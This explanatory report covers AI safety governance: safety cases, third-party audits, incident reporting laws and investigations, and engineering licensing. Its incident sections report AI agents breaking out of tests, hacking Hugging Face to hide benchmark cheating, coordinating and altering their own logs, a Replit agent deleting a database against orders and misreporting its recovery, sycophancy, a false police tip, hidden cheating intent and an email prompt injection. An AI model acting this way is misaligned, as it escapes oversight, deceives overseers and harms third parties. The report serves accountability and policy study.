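| The model cannot do the tasks | It failed all 40 tasks in ten attempts each | More attempts might succeed |
| The testers saw the model's full ability | They gave it good tools and extra training | The model may have recognised the test and held back |

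The last column is often the most useful because it gives a reviewer something to investigate. It also shows why a conclusion that depends on several fairly strong claims can be weaker than any of them. If each of the three claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

This argument no longer works for the leading models. Defense One describes Anthropic's Mythos as a powerful cybersecurity model that has made officials worry about how quickly AI can find weaknesses in computer networks. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out other arguments for capable models. A developer could argue that outside controls would stop the model from causing a catastrophe, or that the model would behave well even without them. Eventually, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust.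 All of these arguments are harder to support than one based on a list of failed tasks.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain danger thresholds. But the company reviews its own safety case, while a British oil company needs its regulator to accept its safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The danger had been in the design for decades, and a recent safety case should have exposed it.

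Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, described in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) how this happened. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared much of the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Its staff left more than 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified, but gave their customer the impression they had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

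Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove a conclusion they already believed.

A frontier developer could easily repeat this mistake. Its employees may believe that a model is safe because the previous one caused no disaster, and may be writing the safety case a week before a planned release. The company could pay a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and give the reviewer both documents. It could also record how often a review has delayed or changed a release. If dozens of reviews have never done so, the company is probably treating them as a formality.

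### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Several developers had recently disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

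- Staff monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies already handle their accounts in a similar way. This helps because an outside auditor who meets resistance from managers can go to the board. At Boeing, by contrast, some of the officials who assessed the 737 MAX never learned how powerful its software had become.

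The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could both keep their promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited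 firms, but the objection is correct. The steamboat law of 1838 also required an inspection without defining one, and it had no detectable effect on explosions.

### Who is independent enough?

Earlier in September, the heads of several frontier developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and others responded with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must control what they publish. Developers should also bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

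The Forum also has a longer standard on independence, AEF-1, which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Rules could fix most of those problems, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait a year before accepting one. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission for the next test has a reason to be lenient in this one, even if the developer pays them nothing. Government inspectors don't have this problem if the law guarantees them access.

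Developers may also want outsiders to help with testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessors can check a developer's safety conclusions with other methods and provide extra staff or specialist knowledge during busy periods of testing. Extra staff are useful, but the public learns much less from a report by people hired to help the developer's own team than from an audit.

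The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the body assigned the work, an evaluator would not lose its income for displeasing a developer. The body would still need a way to make developers give evaluators access.

### Laws that require an audit

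Three American states went further than the accord in 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes what they enacted. It was published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised some of the lawmakers. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. California will set standards for auditors and keep a register of them, and only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors.

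The Californian approach deals directly with Desai's objection, but it also carries a risk. In 2024, *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, raised the possibility that overly strict credentials would reduce the supply of evaluators. If only a few firms qualify, developers may wait months for an audit, or the firms may rush their work.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), drafted in Congress, would create a national system in which licensed organisations audit frontier developers and judge whether they are controlling catastrophic risks well enough. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The draft defines a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than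 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through certain events. These include an AI system's help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the model's escape from its developer's control.

Under the draft's unusual definition of "acceptable", a developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage would cause $100 million in damage a year on average. It would pass if its benefits were worth $200 million a year, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to meet the one-in-a-billion target for each catastrophic failure condition, however profitable the aircraft is. An auditor would also have to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, and nobody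 has a reliable way to do that.

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June 2026. According to Khan (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it, and it can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission evaluates a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a risk on a European scale, so it doesn't examine every model before release.

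The EU relies largely on a voluntary code of practice for routine testing. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of qualified evaluators could therefore leave some of these models without outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held about the qualifications and independence evaluators need.

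| Route | Compulsory for developers? | Who examines them | Rules for choosing the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | No | Government agencies | The government does the testing |
| White House Accord | No | An outside auditor or evaluator | None beyond the word "independent" |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | An independent auditor | The auditor must be independent |
| California laws | They regulate the auditors | Registered auditors | A state register, with standards to follow |
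| Great American AI Act (draft) | It would be | A licensed organisation | A licence |
| EU AI Act | Yes, when the Commission decides | The Commission or its experts | The Commission appoints them |

### How a required audit can fail

Compulsory audits don't necessarily change anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on only 18. The law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or exempt.

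The Center warns that a badly designed system could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each current approach is open to at least one of these criticisms. The June order concerns models about to reach the public, so it can miss harm from a model that a developer uses only internally. The accord covers training as well as release, but a company could satisfy it with a friendly auditor and then advertise the result.

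The House draft concentrates on catastrophes, so an auditor could approve a developer whose chatbot tells employers and landlords that illegal practices are allowed, as New York City's chatbot did. Other laws may be better suited to that problem, but customers could easily mistake the audit for general approval of the developer. An audit report should state prominently which risks the auditor did not examine.

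The European system is strongest on independence, because the Commission chooses its own experts and developers can't refuse them. Its weakness is capacity, because the Commission can investigate any model but needs enough skilled people to know which ones to investigate, and developers can pay those people more.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

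Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by keeping out their competitors. The concern is reasonable because the cost of an audit doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million a year but only 0.05% of the revenue of one earning $10 billion. A large developer might welcome that cost if it drove smaller rivals out of business.

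Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small companies, as the House draft does, or by charging developers according to their size. Some parts of Amodei's plan would also burden the leading developers most. A 90-day wait would most set back the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic, and a power to block training would apply to that company too.

Self-regulation can also favour the largest companies, since the six that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards among themselves. Lawmakers who want to prevent capture can look at who writes the standard, who picks the auditor and who can overrule a favourable report. Amodei's plan would at least let the government stop a company from training a model, a decision the accord leaves to the company.

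## Reporting and investigating AI incidents, 2020–2026

Auditors and testers look for weaknesses before a system causes harm. They will miss some, and other developers can learn from the resulting failures only if they hear about them. In 1974 United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles airport never reached TWA's pilots. AI companies similarly know far more about their own failures than about their competitors'. Since 2020 researchers have collected public reports of AI incidents, companies have published some of their own investigations, and governments have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents.

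### Collections of public reports

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. Its editors group news stories and public submissions about one event into a single record, and by 2025 they had listed more than 1,000 events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers and groups news stories automatically. A third collection, AIAAIC, also lists public controversies about AI.

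These collections don't all count the same things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD calls an event an incident only if harm occurred. The OECD monitor tracks possible harm separately as "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. It is also unclear whether one faulty model that harms 10,000 people counts as one incident or 10,000.

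Editors label incidents so that researchers can look for patterns, but press reports often lack the necessary detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign. A simple scheme would label both as collisions that caused injuries, although engineers would need to fix a different fault in each case.

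General collections also rarely record what an agent had permission to do or what set off its failure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events made public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation. One person settled the labels and another checked them all, but the second person could see the first's choices, so the check doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree.

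| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure that no attacker caused | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness disclosed so that the maker could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. This share is not the chance that an agent's failure causes harm, because it also depends on how many weaknesses researchers disclose. Another 199 disclosures with the same results would lower it to 27% without making any agent safer. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted.

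Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that agents attempted, which no collection of public reports includes. If the press reports 20 failures of an agent that people used for ten million tasks, and two failures of another that they used for 100,000, the first agent has ten times as many reports but a tenth of the failure rate. These rates are accurate only if the press reported every failure of both agents.

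Among the registry's 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that act only when a user asks. This comparison is misleading because 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from it about whether autonomy makes agents more harmful.

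The researchers recommend using the registry to find gaps in tests. For example, every test in a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents involves an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures without one. A developer who relied only on that set would never test whether an agent deletes files on its own initiative. Their employer sells security products for agents, which the researchers acknowledge as a conflict of interest, but anyone can check this gap by reading the tests.

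### Three failures in ordinary products

Press reports describe what went wrong, but usually only the company can find out why. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database in a project by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent had access to the live database while it was still developing the program, and it did not need approval for each command. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

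Outsiders could follow much of the story from the screenshots Lemkin had posted, but they did not have the agent's complete logs. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account whether or not it is true.

OpenAI had a different kind of failure that April, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. Ezell and colleagues report that the suspected cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change gave more weight to users' ratings, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Some testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and its other scores looked good. The company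 promised to test for flattery in future and to let such problems block a release.

ChatGPT users could confirm that the flattery had appeared and then gone away, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the cause, and even OpenAI was not certain of it. To find out which changes mattered together, engineers would have to train a version of the model with every combination of them, or 32 versions for five changes.

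In September 2025, after weeks of user complaints that Claude's answers were getting worse, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the software that runs its models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but reached 16% in the worst hour after engineers changed how they distributed requests among servers. The second was a wrong setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, and could cause a server to leave out the most probable next token when choosing among candidates.

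Anthropic corrected the routing and the setting, and replaced the calculation that triggered the compiler fault. Its tests had missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the company planned more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. Its privacy rules had also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users could see the stray characters themselves but could not check the percentages Anthropic reported.

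### Agents that left their tests

The most serious disclosures came in 2026, when several developers reported that their agents had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

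OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system and let testing resume, but those in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

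OpenAI found several causes in the models' training and in the test. Agents had learned to get credit for tasks by cheating, and they rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents also adopted goals from other agents' messages, so an agent that hesitated might continue after another told it to.

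The company isolated the model most responsible, delayed some training, tightened the barriers around its tests, and began checking agents' written reasoning more closely. These are sensible responses to the causes it found, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well they work.

Outsiders learned much more about this incident than about the earlier ones. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

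The investigators found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating. Many people had believed that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but the agents had already found a way to produce answers. OpenAI added that its scoring didn't include the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

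The investigators had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, Mission Local reports, and they concentrated on one week in July. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself, which left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Hugging Face published a separate technical report on what had happened to its servers, which let outsiders check that part of the account.

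The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of the institute's tests.

In October Anthropic reported more cases, some involving government websites. In most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police received the tip and marked it as spam, but only Anthropic had records of what the model was doing when it wrote the message. Anthropic took two months to find and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

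### What the law requires

All these companies published their accounts voluntarily. Reporting laws exist, but they mostly apply after people have come to serious harm.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, caused by a high-risk system | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | A national regulator | No |
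| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Only deception that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California |

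Article 73 concerns high-risk products such as hiring tools. The Act separately requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Hugging Face breach was the first major test of California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may not have had to report it. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A state official told lawmakers on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

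Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood reported on 26 August that some agents had altered records of their own actions. This finding makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but the alterations became known only through an investigation that the law did not require. If a developer has to report an incident only after establishing both deception and catastrophic risk, it can easily conclude that it has no duty to report. Even a legally required report can contain little more than a date and a short summary.

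The public can't tell how many reports California has received. The state's law took effect in January 2026, and the state has set up a confidential channel for reports. People cannot obtain them through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The governor and legislature will receive an anonymous annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and the first is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Europe's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. None of the three laws in the table has therefore produced figures the public can check yet.

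Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

Governments in California and Europe responded to the disclosures. California's attorney general opened an investigation of the OpenAI breach. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission's powers over developers would not apply to these incidents, which happened during such tests.

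A bill in Congress would come closer to covering near misses by requiring developers to report some of them. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a broader reporting duty means more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. An agency could reduce that work by asking for a few lines about each minor event and a full account only of those it chooses to follow up.

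### People and monitors

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services (Yan and colleagues, 2025) in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors easily detect outages, but companies often learn about wrong answers from customers.

The 38.3% is a share of the incidents that somebody noticed, and the study can't say how many nobody did. A company could estimate that number by comparing two independent ways of detecting failures. Suppose that monitors catch 60 incidents in a month, people catch 50, and 30 appear on both lists. People therefore found half of the incidents that monitors caught. If they also found half of all incidents, there were 100 in total:

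60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 failures, so about 20 are on neither list. The estimate is reliable only if the two ways of detecting failures are independent. If both tend to detect the same obvious failures, the estimate will be too low. Kumar and colleagues reject this use of duplicate reports in their registry because its sources overlap and are not random samples.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who saw it did not stop the test. More alerts would not necessarily have helped, because staff may come to ignore frequent ones. A developer could reduce this risk by deciding in advance that certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should not, will always stop a test.

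### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

Once a company knows about a failure, it has to work out the cause. Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, in which investigators look beyond the pilot's last mistake to training, supervision and management. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
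- Contextual factors come from the particular task. The request may be unclear, a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, or the agent may have more permissions than it needs.
- Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that follow. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

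Applying the method to Replit's agent suggests several possible remedies. The agent's access to the live database was a contextual factor, and the lack of an approval step was a system factor. The agent made a cognitive error when it ran the deletion despite an instruction to change nothing. Training might make that error rarer, but removing the agent's access to the live database would have been a more reliable remedy.

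Investigators need three kinds of records to test such explanations. Activity logs contain the instructions, everything the agent read, its written reasoning and each action with a timestamp. System records identify the exact version of the model and list recent changes. Tool records show what each tool allowed the agent to do, any errors it returned and the tool's state before and after each use. Without tool records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored an error message or never received one.

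Ezell and colleagues tried the method on a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which an attacker could have used to extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information they could suggest a factor in each group, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to identify the instructions as hostile or had identified them and followed them anyway, and the two failures need different repairs. The example usefully shows what the logs are for, but one case can't show whether different investigators would reach the same conclusions.

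A model's written reasoning is valuable evidence, and OpenAI relied on it heavily in its investigation, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intention to cheat instead of giving it up. Investigators should therefore compare the reasoning with the agent's actions.

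Companies may also delete logs before anyone investigates. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' requests and answers for 30 days, and longer if they broke its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing by default. An investigator who learned of a failure after two months, as happened with the false police tip, might find no record of the customer's conversation. Keeping all logs longer would put more private information at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that do risky work, such as handling money.

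### The case for an investigation board

Some researchers want an independent body to investigate AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents. The OpenAI breach is a strong argument for one, because the company decided which week the outside investigators would concentrate on and which questions they would not examine. A board with legal powers could have asked why staff let the test continue. It could also have compared the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to see whether they shared a cause, which no single company can do.

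Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US agency with more power than the transport board, which can only recommend changes. A developer would write a safety case, an argument that the model does not threaten national security, before releasing a frontier model. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. The agency would investigate and could order every relevant developer to make improvements.

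This definition handles near misses well, because the developer states in advance what would prove its safety case wrong. But a vague safety case would make few events reportable, so someone has to check it first. Ortega also limits the proposal to models that the public can already use, so it would not have covered the breach at Hugging Face, which mainly involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Confidential reporting could bring in cases that no law covers. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a centre for voluntary reports at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. Like NASA, the institute has expertise but does not punish anyone. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report failures and dangerous discoveries, and those who shared their reports could see other people's sooner or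 in more detail. They estimated that the centre would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a competitor might recognise one from a single technical detail. The centre could combine several reports into one warning, but this would delay the warning until enough reports arrived. The problem is smaller for the thousands of companies that build products on those models.

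Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from publishing frank accounts of their mistakes, because anyone who sues them could use those accounts against them. Aviation law keeps the transport board's final report out of damages cases, and a similar rule could protect an AI investigator's conclusions. Courts should still be able to demand the logs. Otherwise a company could keep evidence from its victims by handing it to the investigator.

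Trade secrets are a weaker objection to outside investigation than they may seem. The METR and Redwood investigators worked with confidential records at OpenAI's offices. They stated that, apart from exceptions they identified, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A board could also read secret material and publish only what others need to know. It would need strict rules to stop its staff from using one developer's secrets to help another.

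Many language model failures cannot be replayed exactly, because answers vary, suppliers withdraw old versions and websites change. A rare failure may not recur even if investigators recreate the original conditions. If it happens once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 replays. Investigators can use an agent's logs as crash investigators use recorders and wreckage to study accidents they can't replay, provided that the developer kept the logs and the agent could not alter them. Some agents at OpenAI did alter records of their actions, so developers need to store a copy where agents cannot reach it.

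A board would also have to choose its cases, because agents fail far more often than airliners crash. It could investigate every death and every escape from a test, and take a random sample of lesser failures. Without the sample, it would mostly learn about failures already in the news.

StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a smaller version of the idea, proposed for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy by Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy. The office gives some companies relief from particular rules while they try out new products under supervision. Under Sipics's plan, when a product caused harm, officials, developers and outside experts would work together to find the cause rather than someone to punish. Companies in the programme would pledge to publish the findings.

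This is still a proposal, so there are no results yet. Utah is a reasonable place to try it because the state can make the pledge a condition of relief from its rules, though this incentive would only reach companies that want something from the state.

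## Professional duties and licensing, 1907–2026

A profession makes a named person answerable for the result, which audits, insurance and incident reporting can leave out. When a structural engineer seals the drawings for a bridge, that engineer personally vouches for them. The engineer must refuse to seal an unsafe design, and can lose the right to practise for sealing one.

If an ordinary employee refuses to skip a safety test, the manager can give the job to someone else. A licence makes refusal harder to get around, because anyone else who could legally seal the drawings would also risk losing their licence. People who ran steamboat boilers already faced this risk under the law of 1852, which let inspectors revoke their licences for negligence.

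### From Wyoming to Texas

In 1907 Wyoming's state engineer, Clarence Johnston, complained that lawyers, notaries and others were drawing maps for water permits and signing them as engineers or surveyors, according to the engineer Kenneth Todd. Johnston and several colleagues wrote a bill that required anyone using either title to register with a state board. *Professional Regulation*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes opposition from people who had benefited from the lack of standards, but the legislature passed the bill that year.

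Johnston later reported a change "in the character of maps and plans" that applicants filed, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*. He had championed the law, so he was not a neutral judge of it. As with the boiler code, a better test would compare states that acted early with states that acted late, and the states acted far enough apart to allow this. Only three more states had followed Wyoming by 1917, according to the Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science*. By 1934 the total was 28, and NSPE's *100 years engineering licensure* lists Montana as the last, in 1947.

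On 18 March 1937, gas exploded under a new school in New London, in the East Texas oilfield. NOAA's *For Today's Responders, 1937 Texas Tragedy Still Carries Lessons for Avoiding Disaster* (2015) reports that the explosion killed almost 300 of the 500 pupils and 40 teachers, and that nobody had smelled the gas building up in the basement. Many people blamed the disaster at least partly on poor engineering. Within months, Texas passed a law barring anyone without a licence from practising or offering to practise as an engineer, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*.

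The licensing law was only loosely connected to the cause. To save money, the school had tapped a pipe carrying waste gas from the oilfield. A licensed engineer might have objected, but only if consulted. Texas also began requiring suppliers to add a strong smell to gas, which dealt with the danger directly.

### The industrial exemption

Far fewer engineers needed a licence than these laws suggest. Knight and Leveson explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) that nearly all states exempted federal employees and engineers who worked for a manufacturer or other company. The laws mainly covered people who sold engineering services directly to the public, or who approved designs for buildings, roads and similar projects that a state agency had to check. Even on those projects, only the person who approved the design needed a licence.

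In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. A company that makes aircraft or medical devices could employ hundreds of engineers without one. Defenders of this exemption from licensing usually argue that regulation and lawsuits hold the company responsible for its products. But an unlicensed engineer whose manager wants to ship an unsafe product cannot cite a licence as grounds for refusing.

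### The dispute over software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas licensing board began to license software engineers. It asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an examination. The ACM's council came out against licensing in May 1999 and withdrew from the societies' joint committee a year later. The council thought that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give such a guarantee.

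Knight and Leveson led a task force that examined licensing for the ACM. Leveson had reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, so she knew the harm bad software could do, but the task force unanimously rejected licensing. Some of its objections were practical. Every candidate had to pass an eight-hour general engineering examination that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The questions were all multiple-choice because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. Examiners updated the questions about every three years.

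The task force also doubted that a licence would protect anyone. Companies wrote almost all safety-critical software, so under the industrial exemption nearly everyone involved would not need a licence. Experts had not agreed on what a safety-critical programmer needed to know. The examination tested only minimal competence, and because one licence covered every kind of engineering, engineers had to judge for themselves what they were qualified to do.

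Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson feared that licensing would change this, and that juries and insurers would then decide what counted as good engineering. Insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year.

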